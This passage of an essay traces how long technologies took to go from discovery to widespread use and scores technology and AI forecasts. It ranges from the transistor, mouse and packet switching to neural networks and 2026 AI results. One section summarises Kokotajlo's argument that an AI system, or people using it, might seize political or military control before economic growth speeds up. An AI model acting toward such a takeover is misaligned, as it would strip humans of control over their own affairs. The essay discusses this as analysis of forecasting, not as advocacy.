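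Laws (2013), in *Who Invented the Transistor?*, adds that Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker independently built much the same device in Paris in early 1948. The two groups succeeded within months of each other, which suggests that the conditions for the invention were in place. Through wartime radar research, scientists on both sides of the Atlantic had learned to make very pure germanium, a material Lilienfeld never had.

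Bell's manufacturing company opened the first assembly line for transistors in 1951 and made 6,000 that year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Switching to Silicon*. In 1952 Sonotone sold a hearing aid with one transistor and two vacuum tubes, the glass amplifiers that transistors later replaced. Hearing aid users would pay extra for a small device that used little power. The Computer History Museum's *1952* reports that 97 per cent of hearing aids used only transistors by 1954.

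By that measure, the transistor went from discovery to widespread use in seven years. But Nelson reported in 1962 that vacuum tube sales were still worth roughly double transistor sales. Workers had made the early transistors by hand, and a slammed door could change how one behaved. Bell spent more on making transistors reliable and cheap to produce than on the research that led to them.

Lilienfeld's design, which engineers now call a field-effect transistor, took much longer. Laws dates the first successful one to 1959, when Dawon Kahng built it at Bell Laboratories, and the first commercial sales to 1964, 39 years after the Canadian patent application. Nearly all transistors made today are of this kind. A list of inventions could accurately give the transistor a delay of either five or 39 years.

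### The computer mouse

Doug Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought of the mouse in 1961 during a conference session on computer graphics. Two small wheels at right angles would roll across the desk, and the computer would move a pointer on the screen to match. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, his colleague Bill English built the first prototype in the autumn of 1964. The Computer History Museum's *The Mouse* dates Engelbart's first design to 1963.

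Engelbart's team tested the mouse against other pointing devices, including a joystick, a light pen and a knee-operated pointer. People were faster with the mouse and made fewer mistakes. These results, published in 1965, are the nearest thing to a discovery in the mouse's history, though they came after the invention. The Stanford Research Institute applied for a patent two years later. That delay was much shorter than the average for patents that cite research on human-computer interaction, probably because the team already knew about the research.

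It is also uncertain who first sold a mouse. In Germany, Rainer Mallebrein developed one with a rolling ball for the electronics firm Telefunken. According to *From hand to computer*, by the German computer museum HNF, the firm offered it with a mainframe from 1968. The hobbyist behind the website e-basteln thinks the date of the first sale is unclear, and traces the earliest verifiable installation to Munich in 1972. Buxton (2008), in *The Long Nose of Innovation*, believes the PERQ workstation of 1980 was the first commercial computer to use a mouse. Scientific American's *The Origin of the Computer Mouse* instead names the Xerox Star of 1981.

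Mallebrein saw his mouse as an upside-down trackball (a ball that the user turns in its socket), so he did not think he had invented anything or that it was worth a patent. Buxton recounts in *Some Milestones in Computer Input Devices* that Xerox patented a ball mouse in 1974.

Apple's Macintosh brought the mouse to public attention in 1984. Buxton thinks it became ubiquitous only in 1995, with Microsoft's Windows 95. The journalist Tim Lee, quoted in Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long*, puts its wide adoption in the early 1990s. Neither gives the share of computer users who used a mouse, so both dates are informed impressions. By either date, the whole delay was about thirty years.

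Part of that time was spent waiting for cheap computing power. A mouse is of little use without windows and icons to point at, and Mother Jones adds that the Z80, a cheap processor of the 1970s, could not run them. The Macintosh's processor could barely run them. Klein similarly attributed the heart pacemaker's slow progress to the components it lacked. Engelbart's patent expired before most people had a mouse, and he earned no royalties from it.

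### Packet switching

Computers on the internet divide a message into small packets, which travel separately, and the receiving computer puts them back in order. A telephone call in the 1960s, by contrast, occupied a line until it ended, even when nobody was speaking. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the RAND Corporation in California and Britain's National Physical Laboratory worked on packet networks between 1961 and 1967, at first without knowing of one another.

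The US Defense Department then paid for a network called the ARPANET. Engineers installed its first switching computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969, according to the Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997). Telenet began selling a public packet-switching service in 1975. Lee dates wide consumer adoption of the internet in the United States to about 2000, when roughly half of adults were online. Widespread use came 31 years after the first network and up to 39 years after the earliest theory.

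Half of American adults were online by 2000, most of them for email and the web. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989, and Mosaic, the browser that made it popular, appeared in 1993, only seven years before that point. Packet switching was one of many contributions to the internet these people used, just as many events contributed to each missile that Project Hindsight studied, and each contribution has its own delay.

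### Public-key cryptography

With an ordinary cipher, two people must agree on a secret key before exchanging messages, which is awkward for strangers. In public-key cryptography, each person has two keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the published key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the other key can read it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical method, which works because multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from the product.

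Twenty years later the British government revealed earlier work at GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency. James Ellis had shown by 1970 that such a system was possible, and Clifford Cocks had found essentially the 1977 method in 1973. Cocks has the better claim to the discovery, but the agency kept his work secret, so no firm could use it. The published dates are therefore more useful for measuring how quickly industry takes up science.

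The underlying mathematics is much older. The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) describes number theory as a branch of pure mathematics that had no applications for hundreds of years. The 1977 method rests on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, so a delay counted from the theorem would exceed two centuries.

Firms sold products based on public-key methods in the 1980s, and Lotus Notes, an office communication program, brought the methods to a large market starting in 1989. Web browsers began using them to protect card payments in the mid-1990s. Ordinary web pages adopted them more slowly, and Firefox users did not load more than half of their pages over encrypted connections until early 2017.

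| Advance | Discovery | Invention | First sale | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1931 (theory) or 1947 (effect) | 1925 (patent) or 1947 (working device) | 1951–52 | 1954 in hearing aids, after 1962 in electronics generally |
| Mouse | 1965 (test results) | 1961 (idea) or 1964 (prototype) | between 1968 and 1981 | early 1990s or 1995 |
| Packet switching | 1961–67 | 1969 | 1975 | about 2000 |
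| Public-key cryptography | 1973 (secret) or 1976 (published) | 1973 or 1977 | 1980s | mid-1990s for online payments, 2017 for web pages |

### The National Research Council's chart

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, charted many such histories on one page. It first published the chart in 1995, in a report on federal spending on computing research, and later updated it. Each field has its own row, with time running from left to right. Parallel lines mark the years of university research, the years of industrial research and the years after the market reached a billion dollars. Arrows show where ideas or people moved between them. The lines look like tyre tracks, so people call it the "tire-tracks chart".

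In the 2003 version, the Council puts 10 to 15 years between fundamental research and the introduction of a new category of product, but it also says that every case on the chart took decades to get from first concept to successful market. Its examples support the longer figure. Serious work on speech recognition began in the early 1970s, and the first successful program for dictating continuous speech to a personal computer came out in 1997. Programmers worked out how to shade three-dimensional images in the 1960s, but consumer products did not use the methods until the 1990s.

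A product category can exist for years before it has a successful market, which could explain the gap between the two figures. But the Council also repeats its 1995 conclusion that at least 10 years, and more often 15, pass between initial research and "commercial success", which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of decades.

Inflation alone can push a market over the billion-dollar line, since a billion dollars in 1975 bought about as much as $3.4 billion did in 2003. Sales of semiconductor devices, including transistors, were $15 million in 1954, and Time's *Transistor Transition*, from the late 1950s, reported a forecast of more than $1 billion for 1967. On that forecast, the transistor's market would have reached the line about 20 years after the discovery, although nearly every new hearing aid had used transistors since 1954.

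The Council says in the caption that its examples are "illustrative rather than exhaustive". It chose them from many that people had suggested over the years, to keep the chart readable, and this limits what anyone can conclude from it. The Council observes that industry alone did not provide the necessary research in any of the examples, but the caption describes them as examples of government-sponsored research, so the selection made this result almost certain. The transistor, which came from a private laboratory, would not have fit well. Advocates of research spending have shown the chart to Congress, where people could easily overlook how the examples were chosen.

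Credit is also debatable within a row. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began with a 1970 paper by Edgar Codd of IBM. According to the Council, IBM pioneered the concept but didn't sell it, and publicly funded research at Berkeley developed it enough for start-ups to commercialize. But the company that became Oracle, which was selling a relational database in 1979, worked largely from papers that IBM's researchers had published.

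### Products already in the laboratory

Buxton, who worked at Microsoft, based his 2008 column on the same histories, which Butler Lampson had presented to the Council. He counted the years from a technology's inception until it became a billion-dollar industry, and found that 20 was typical and 30 not unusual. He concluded that any technology likely to have a large effect in the next ten years is already at least ten years old.

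Buxton called this the "long nose" of innovation, after the long, low stretch on a graph of activity before the steep rise. He thought companies gave too much credit to invention and too little to refinement. In his view, someone who shortens the nose by 10 to 20 per cent contributes at least as much as the person who had the idea.

The glass on mobile phones is an example of an invention that found its use decades later. According to the National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014), Corning introduced an unusually strong glass in 1961, could not find a steady market for it and shelved it in 1971. In 2007 Apple wanted a thin, tough screen for the iPhone and gave Corning six weeks, so the company's scientists reworked the old glass.

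Buxton's rule is probably true of most products, but it does little to predict which ones will succeed, because laboratories have many ten-year-old ideas that will never become products. The rule is also hard to refute. Buxton requires only that the basic concept was known, or that someone who looked could have found it, and almost every new product has a precursor at least ten years old.

According to a 2005 defence-policy study quoted in the National Research Council's 2014 report, the breakthroughs behind electronics and computers came in the 1940s and 1950s, and the rapid advances since then have been a very successful effort to exploit them. The transistor fits this account, since both main types worked by 1959. Packet switching and public-key cryptography came later, so they contradict it unless "breakthrough" means only hardware.

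### Seventeen years for software methods

Software methods are harder to date than machines because a way of organising a program has no shipping date. In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle tried to date them to find out how to speed up the spread of new software technology. They studied Unix, compilers, structured programming and cost estimation methods, among other things.

Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes six phases of maturation. Basic research lasts until somebody states a key idea or a clear problem. Concept formulation ends with a published solution or a demonstration. In the development phase, people try the technology out and extend it until a usable version exists. In the fourth phase its developers apply it to real problems, and in the fifth people outside the group do so. The last phase is popularization, with milestones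 when the technology has reached 40 and 70 per cent of the community.

*Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) reports that software technologies took 17 years on average, with a range of 11 to 23, to get from concept formulation to the point where popularization could begin. This figure is not comparable with the 17 years that medical researchers quote, because the period measured starts with an idea and ends before most programmers have adopted the technology.

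Locklear gives the phase reached by 1985 for 14 of the technologies, and only six had reached the last phase. The delays for the other eight had not yet ended, so truncation affects these cases as it does lists of inventions.

Pfleeger criticized Redwine and Riddle for their loose definition of a technology, which covered products, general ideas and official standards. One of the six technologies that had become popular was an Air Force regulation on acquiring software, which spreads because people have to obey it. Pfleeger also objected to measuring popularity against all software developers, since some methods suit only a few of them. Redwine and Riddle themselves thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timetable from those of others.

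### Which machine was the first computer?

The most famous argument about a starting date in computing is over which machine was the first computer. The answer depends on which features a computer must have, and each of four machines comes first under a different definition.

| Machine | First worked | Claim to be first | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, built by Konrad Zuse in Berlin | 1941 | Followed a program automatically | Electronic parts (it used relays) and instructions for choosing between steps |
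| Atanasoff–Berry computer, Iowa | about 1942 | Calculated with electronic tubes | Any way to change its task, which was solving sets of linear equations |
| ENIAC, Philadelphia | 1945 | Electronic, and could do many kinds of calculation | A program in memory (operators rewired it for each new task) |
| Manchester "Baby" | 1948 | Ran a program from its own electronic memory | Enough memory for useful work |

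The Manchester machine ran its first program on 21 June 1948. The program's 17 instructions took 52 minutes to find the largest proper factor of 262,144. The machine kept its program in memory, as nearly all later computers do. It might therefore be the best choice for the ancestor of the modern laptop, though someone more interested in automatic calculation might choose Zuse's machine. Britain's Colossus, an electronic codebreaking machine of 1944, came before ENIAC, but the government kept it secret until the 1970s and it did only one kind of work.

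In the United States the argument went to court because the owner of the ENIAC patent was demanding royalties from other computer makers. In 1973 a federal judge ruled the patent invalid, partly because he found that ENIAC's designers had taken ideas from John Atanasoff, whom one of them had visited in 1941. The ruling settled the royalty dispute but did not end the argument among historians.

The delay depends on which machine counts as the first computer. Zuse leased a later machine to a university in Zurich in 1950, and manufacturers in Britain and the United States delivered computers to customers in 1951. That makes nine years from Zuse's Z3 to the first commercial use, but only two from the Manchester machine. The count could start even earlier, with Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which described an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation if given the right instructions. Widespread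 use is also hard to date. Large companies had computers by the 1960s, while half of American households did not have one until about 2000.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, or weights. Its developers train it on examples, gradually changing the weights to reduce its errors. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early version, the perceptron, in 1958, but researchers then had no good way to train networks with several layers.

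Backpropagation solved that problem. It works back from the error in the network's output through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed, so that a computer can correct all the weights together. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, set out the underlying calculation in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known with a 1986 paper in *Nature*.

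The first products followed within about ten years. By the late 1990s banks were using networks trained by backpropagation to read a substantial share of American cheques. But in most other tasks, rival methods did as well or better until 2012. That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right answer was among the network's top five guesses for about 85 per cent of the pictures, compared with 74 per cent for the runner-up.

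Krizhevsky and his colleagues still trained their network by backpropagation, but they had more than a million labelled photographs and two graphics chips, which completed the training in about a week. Neither the photographs nor the chips existed in 1986. Much of the 26-year delay was therefore a wait for components, as it was for the mouse. Commercial use then came quickly, and by 2013 Google was using a similar network to search people's photographs.

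In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer. Most earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words together and calculates how relevant each one is to the others. Many chips can share this work, so developers could train much larger networks on much more text. OpenAI began selling access to one such network, GPT-3, in 2020, and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

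| Step taken as the discovery | Year | Years to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1958 | 64 |
| Calculation behind backpropagation | 1970 | 52 |
| Well-known paper on backpropagation | 1986 | 36 |
| ImageNet result | 2012 | 10 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 5 |

ChatGPT is a questionable end date too. It was free at first, OpenAI had already been selling GPT-3 for two years, and Google had been using a transformer in its search engine since 2019. Counting from the 2017 transformer paper to that first use in a commercial service gives a delay of two years.

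ChatGPT is also a hard case for Buxton's rule. The rule holds with decades to spare if the basic concept is a neural network trained by backpropagation, but fails if it is the transformer, which was published only five years before ChatGPT's release. Buxton could reasonably choose the broader concept. An observer in 2012 who did the same would have known that neural networks might matter in the next decade, but would have known very little about when they would matter or what they would be used for.

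People wrote all these histories because the technologies succeeded. Nobody has calculated the delay for the knee-operated pointer that Engelbart's team tested in the same experiments as the mouse. IBM worked for more than a decade on computers made from superconducting switches and gave up in 1983, so that project has a start date but no date of commercial use.

Which technologies look successful also depends on when they are judged. In the mid-1980s, a historian looking for a commercial success in artificial intelligence would probably have chosen expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had been using one to check customers' orders since 1980. Redwine and Riddle's 1985 study included expert systems, under the name "knowledge-based systems", but left out neural networks.

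## Forecasts that rely on these delays, from the 1960s to AI

Forecasters use past delays to predict when discoveries will become products. If products usually take ten or twenty years to leave the laboratory, then most products of the late 2030s are already in laboratories, and a careful observer might be able to name them. Several people have tried to do so, and enough of their target dates have passed to score the forecasts.

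### Planning for a decade of support

In the 1960s, James Bright proposed that a radical innovation usually takes more than ten years, and often 25. Klein explains that Bright called this a "proposition" rather than a law because it has exceptions, some of them important.

Klein used the proposition to advise managers. Bright had divided the process into eight stages, from a scientific suggestion or a recognised need, through theory, laboratory tests, field trials and first sale, to the product's spread into new uses. An invention reaches the fourth stage when it works as a laboratory model. Klein thought a manager who took on an invention at that stage should expect to support it for roughly a decade before it made significant profits.

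Klein also argued that eight years is a very conservative estimate because there are eight stages. This argument is weak because it depends on each stage taking at least a year and none of them overlapping. In Project Hindsight, about a third of the new knowledge arrived after the weapons' designers already needed it. The chemical inventions in Klein's own data had a median delay of only 8 years from conception, so a chemicals manager who already had a working laboratory model could have planned for less than a decade.

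The atomic bomb was the best-known exception to these long delays. The American government took it up once the theory existed and paid for several approaches at once through the later stages. Nuclear electricity benefited from that work but still took over 20 years to go from theory to commercial success. Klein thought the bomb might be the exception that proves the rule. But the contrast also suggests that the delay depends on how much someone will spend and whether the product has to be cheap.

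A manager also lacks Bright's knowledge of how the inventions turned out. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, distinguishes describing past progress from asking what a forecaster could have predicted at the time. For example, when aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic, it was unclear whether ships' crossing times were improving by a constant amount or at an increasing rate. Later voyages showed that the improvement was constant, so ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first flight. A forecaster at the time could reasonably have expected a much shorter wait. Similarly, the companies that turned down Chester Carlson could not have known that his invention would succeed after 20 years.

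### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Thirty-three years is longer than the slower of Bright's two figures, so most ideas already in laboratories in 1967 should have had time to reach commercial use.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45 per cent were judged accurate. The best-rated forecasts included widespread use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation,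 cheap missile defence and nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

Lasers, satellites and business computers all existed in 1967, but so did nuclear excavation, which American engineers had used to blast a huge test crater in the Nevada desert in 1962. A working demonstration was therefore not enough to predict which technologies would succeed.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. That could merely mean that they gave each item a good chance, but Muehlhauser pointed to their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which covers probabilities from 17 to 83 per cent. They must therefore have given the items on the main list a probability above 83 per cent, and more than half of those items failed. By comparison,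 untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer are usually right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

Muehlhauser lists some reasons for caution. Nobody polled other experts in 1967, so there is no way to tell whether 45 per cent was a good score for such a list. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were too vague to judge. Kahn and Wiener also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

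Albright reports that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, as the technology behind computers and communications was steadily getting better and cheaper. The economist John Kay, reviewing the same forecasts, noted how little had changed in fabrics and how few people wanted automated grocery shops. He suggested that people may have exaggerated the general pace of change because of electronics, and that the unexciting official statistics may be right.

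Earlier forecasters had a similar record. Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* that fewer than half of the American predictions he collected had come true or were coming true. Experts did little better than anyone else. Forecasters were also significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself, so forecasts of economic change may deserve more doubt than forecasts of new technology.

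Scores like these measure skill poorly, because a forecaster can raise them by choosing easier questions. The annual State of AI Report grades its own twelve-month predictions. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate of 48 per cent is almost the same as Kahn and Wiener's, although their forecasts covered 33 years rather than one.

### Forecasting from falling costs

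Albright's explanation is a reason to forecast from cost trends instead of typical delays. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested this approach on the cost histories of 53 technologies. They found that costs tended to fall exponentially, at different rates for different technologies. They used the data available at past dates to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

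In a simplified version of their model, the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random surprise. Let K be the typical size of the surprise, m the number of years of past data and τ the number of years ahead. The forecast error then has a typical size of

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future surprises, which add up year by year. The second arises because m years of noisy data give a slightly wrong estimate of the trend, and that error recurs in every year of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond's fuller version also lets part of one year's surprise carry over into the next.

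Suppose a product's cost has fallen by about 10 per cent a year for 20 years, with surprises of about 10 per cent. The table gives the forecast, with today's cost as 100.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range that should hold two times in three | Chance that the cost has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 | 54–83 | 9% |
| 7 | 50 | 37–68 | 51% |
| 12 | 30 | 19–47 | 88% |
| 20 | 14 | 7–25 | 98% |

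If buyers will switch to the product once its cost halves, the last column gives the chance that they will have switched by each date. This is more useful than a rule that products take ten years, because it includes a measure of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels and showed how to estimate the probability that one technology will overtake another by a given year. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of such models developed at Oxford.

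These models need a price history, so they cannot start from a discovery that nobody has yet turned into a product. They also forecast costs but not how widely a technology will be used. Electric motors, for example, were on sale for decades before most factory owners found it worthwhile to rebuild their factories around them.

Forecasters often predict a technology's use by fitting an S-shaped curve like the one for hybrid corn. In *Beyond S-curves* (2022), Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues compared such curves with a standard statistical method that projects a series from its own recent values. They found about the same errors with both and recommended the second, simpler method. This fits the hybrid corn case, where early figures were not enough to tell how high the curve would go.

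### Reading the delay in both directions

A laboratory result is an early sign of products, and output is a late sign of discovery. The two signs fail in different ways.

Promising early results often fail to lead to practical use. By 2002, regulators had licensed five of the ideas from 101 medical papers published around 1980 that promised a new treatment or means of prevention. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* compares ChatGPT to the sea withdrawing from a beach before a tsunami. The comparison is apt if a large economic effect usually follows an impressive demonstration, but some demonstrations, such as those of nuclear excavation, have no such effect.

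Economic growth is a late sign of discovery, and a made-up example shows the effect of the delay. An economist thinks it equally likely that scientists did or did not make a major discovery three years ago. If they did, there is a 30 per cent chance that it has already speeded up growth. Either way, there is a 5 per cent chance that growth has speeded up for some unrelated reason.

The probability of the discovery falls only from 50 to 41 per cent if growth has not changed, but rises to 87 per cent if growth has sped up. After twenty years, flat growth would cut the probability to 9 per cent, assuming a real discovery would by then have had a 90 per cent chance of affecting growth. Faster growth is therefore strong evidence of a discovery almost at once, while unchanged growth becomes strong evidence against one only after the usual delay has passed.

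### World output as a clock for AI

AI forecasters have used economic output both to define transformative AI and to estimate when it will arrive. The researcher Ajeya Cotra defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. Others argued that such AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise it would already be adding to growth.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, criticized using output trends to predict when advanced AI will arrive in *Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates*. He argued that improvements in AI cause growth to speed up, so they have to come first. He compared the method to predicting fossil fuel use by extrapolating the world's temperature.

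He gave several reasons why the gap might last for years. The first system able to do a valuable job may cost far more to run than a human worker. Companies have to design and test new products and then build factories, while competing with older firms that paid for their factories long ago. Governments might also keep the best systems for themselves.

Kokotajlo cared about this because he worried about a "point of no return", after which people could no longer prevent a disaster caused by AI. He thought an AI system, or people using one, might gain political or military control faster than anyone could rebuild the economy. As a precedent, he noted that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output took off only around 1850.

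The precedent is loose, and Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on it. The main opposing view came from Paul Christiano, who expected gradual progress, with world output doubling within four years before it first doubled within one. He expected companies to sell each improved system as it appeared, so growth would give some warning. Kokotajlo accepted that this was possible. His case requires only the weaker claim that the two kinds of change could come years apart, in either order, and he gives a good argument for that claim.

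### Adoption over decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that AI's abilities will run well ahead of its economic effects, but they draw a much calmer conclusion. In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which presents their 2025 essay of the same title, Narayanan answers "Over decades" when asked how soon the transformative effects will unfold.

They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, building a better language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. On this account, most of the recent progress in AI has been invention, so counting new models is the wrong way to forecast commercial use.

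Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of earlier technologies, which spread slowly because organisations had to change. A critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI a technology like the others.

The disagreement is partly about what causes delay. If firms wait because staff need training and managers need new procedures, AI might shorten the wait by doing some of that work. If they wait for old power stations to wear out or for a regulator to approve a drug, more capable AI would help much less. The historical records include both kinds of delay, and an average does not separate them.

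### Robots after software

In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI research to speed up first and physical industry to follow more slowly. AI systems can learn office work and research from plentiful records and do both entirely on computers, but data about physical work are expensive to collect. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies, but building millions of robots would take years.

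They expect AI to start by directing human workers, for example through a phone that watches a task and gives advice. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying the gains from better workers (a factor of two), better-run firms (three) and people moving from office jobs to physical work (two). Robots would take over later, and eventually robot factories would build more robot factories.

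The world's robot population most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots building robots might at first double in about a year. As production got cheaper, the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the population. If it doubled after every three, the first three doublings of the population would take three years, the next three a year and a half, the next three nine months, and so on. Even an endless series of these doublings would add up to only six years, so growth would soon run into physical limits.

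Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. The middle step is the most doubtful. The best firms are already about three times as productive as the average one, and the others have not caught up, even though consultants will sell them the methods. AI advice might spread faster than consultants' advice, but Davidson and Hadshar concede that the speed depends on regulation and on how well people adapt. They give an order of events and some growth rates, but no start date.

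### Mathematics without a market

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the reported progress covers roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one had undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

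These mathematical results are clearly discoveries, but they leave almost no trace in output figures, including those for the last quarter of 2026. Anyone can read the manuscripts for free. American national accounts treat a company's research spending as investment, so they record roughly what the work cost, regardless of what the researchers found.

Forecasting products from the manuscripts would be just as hard. Patents rarely cite mathematics directly, and the theorem behind public-key cryptography had no practical use for over two centuries. Some of the 372 problems may matter to industry much sooner, but their publication doesn't show which. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

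Hardly any forecasters expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, as soon as it seems to have done, in September 2026. Formal validation of the result could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports both the survey and the result in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and had himself put the probability of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7 per cent.

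### From test scores to freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures something closer to a product. It tests AI on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings and animated videos. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

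| Date | Best score |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The two middle scores come from DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a short Chinese news item. The latest score is for Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

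The index measures the quality of the AI's work, not sales, since no client has to buy it. Each project also starts from a finished brief, whereas a freelancer has to find out what the client wants and deal with changes of mind. But the index is a much better early sign than a mathematics result, because a market for the work already exists. In most projects, the AI's work fell short of the professional's.

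Bright's advice to plan for a decade after a laboratory demonstration does not fit this case well. Anthropic began selling Fable 5.2 when it announced the results, charging $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. A defender of the advice could fairly call the model an improvement to an existing product rather than a radical innovation. The advice would then apply to language models in general, and the wait for commercial success was either a few years or several decades, depending on which neural-network paper one starts from.

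Anthropic reports that the model's achievements in testing include solutions to two open problems in black hole physics. If a product can make discoveries, it will make some of them after it is first sold.

### Fast sales, slow effects

Todd scored forecasts about AI from the previous 18 months, including his own and those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. The table compares some of the forecasts with the results.

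| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
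| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on national output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The forecasters made their largest errors about what AI could do and smaller ones about sales, and they were right about the wider economy. This is roughly what we would expect if each step follows the one before it after a delay. Todd also suggests a rule for forecasts by company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

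Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found smaller errors. Median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, for example, and the result was 40.7, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too high.

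Predictions of commercial failure have also done badly. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a well-known critic of the industry. Zitron described Meta as a dying company in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. Most of that revenue is from advertising, so the growth is better evidence against Zitron's claim than for AI's commercial success.

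Annualised revenue usually means one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so $100 billion in July corresponds to about $8 billion in that month. This is very fast growth for an industry that began selling chatbots less than four years earlier. But $100 billion is only about a third of 1 per cent of American national output, and many of the customers are abroad.

Sales to other firms also add less to national output than they seem to. Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $1 million a year and keeps handling the same claims with the same staff. Statisticians add the $1 million to the AI company's output and subtract it from the insurer's, because the insurer spent it on a service from another firm. National output does not change until the insurer handles more claims or some of its staff move to other productive work. AI companies can therefore grow very quickly while the industries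 that buy from them produce no more than before.

The latest evidence on productivity is consistent with this. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the chief economist of Apollo Global, an American asset manager, wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry. He also saw no sign that AI was raising productivity growth. He is one commentator, and profits are a poor early indicator, because firms pay for reorganising before they benefit from it. But Todd, who is far more optimistic about AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on output or jobs so far.

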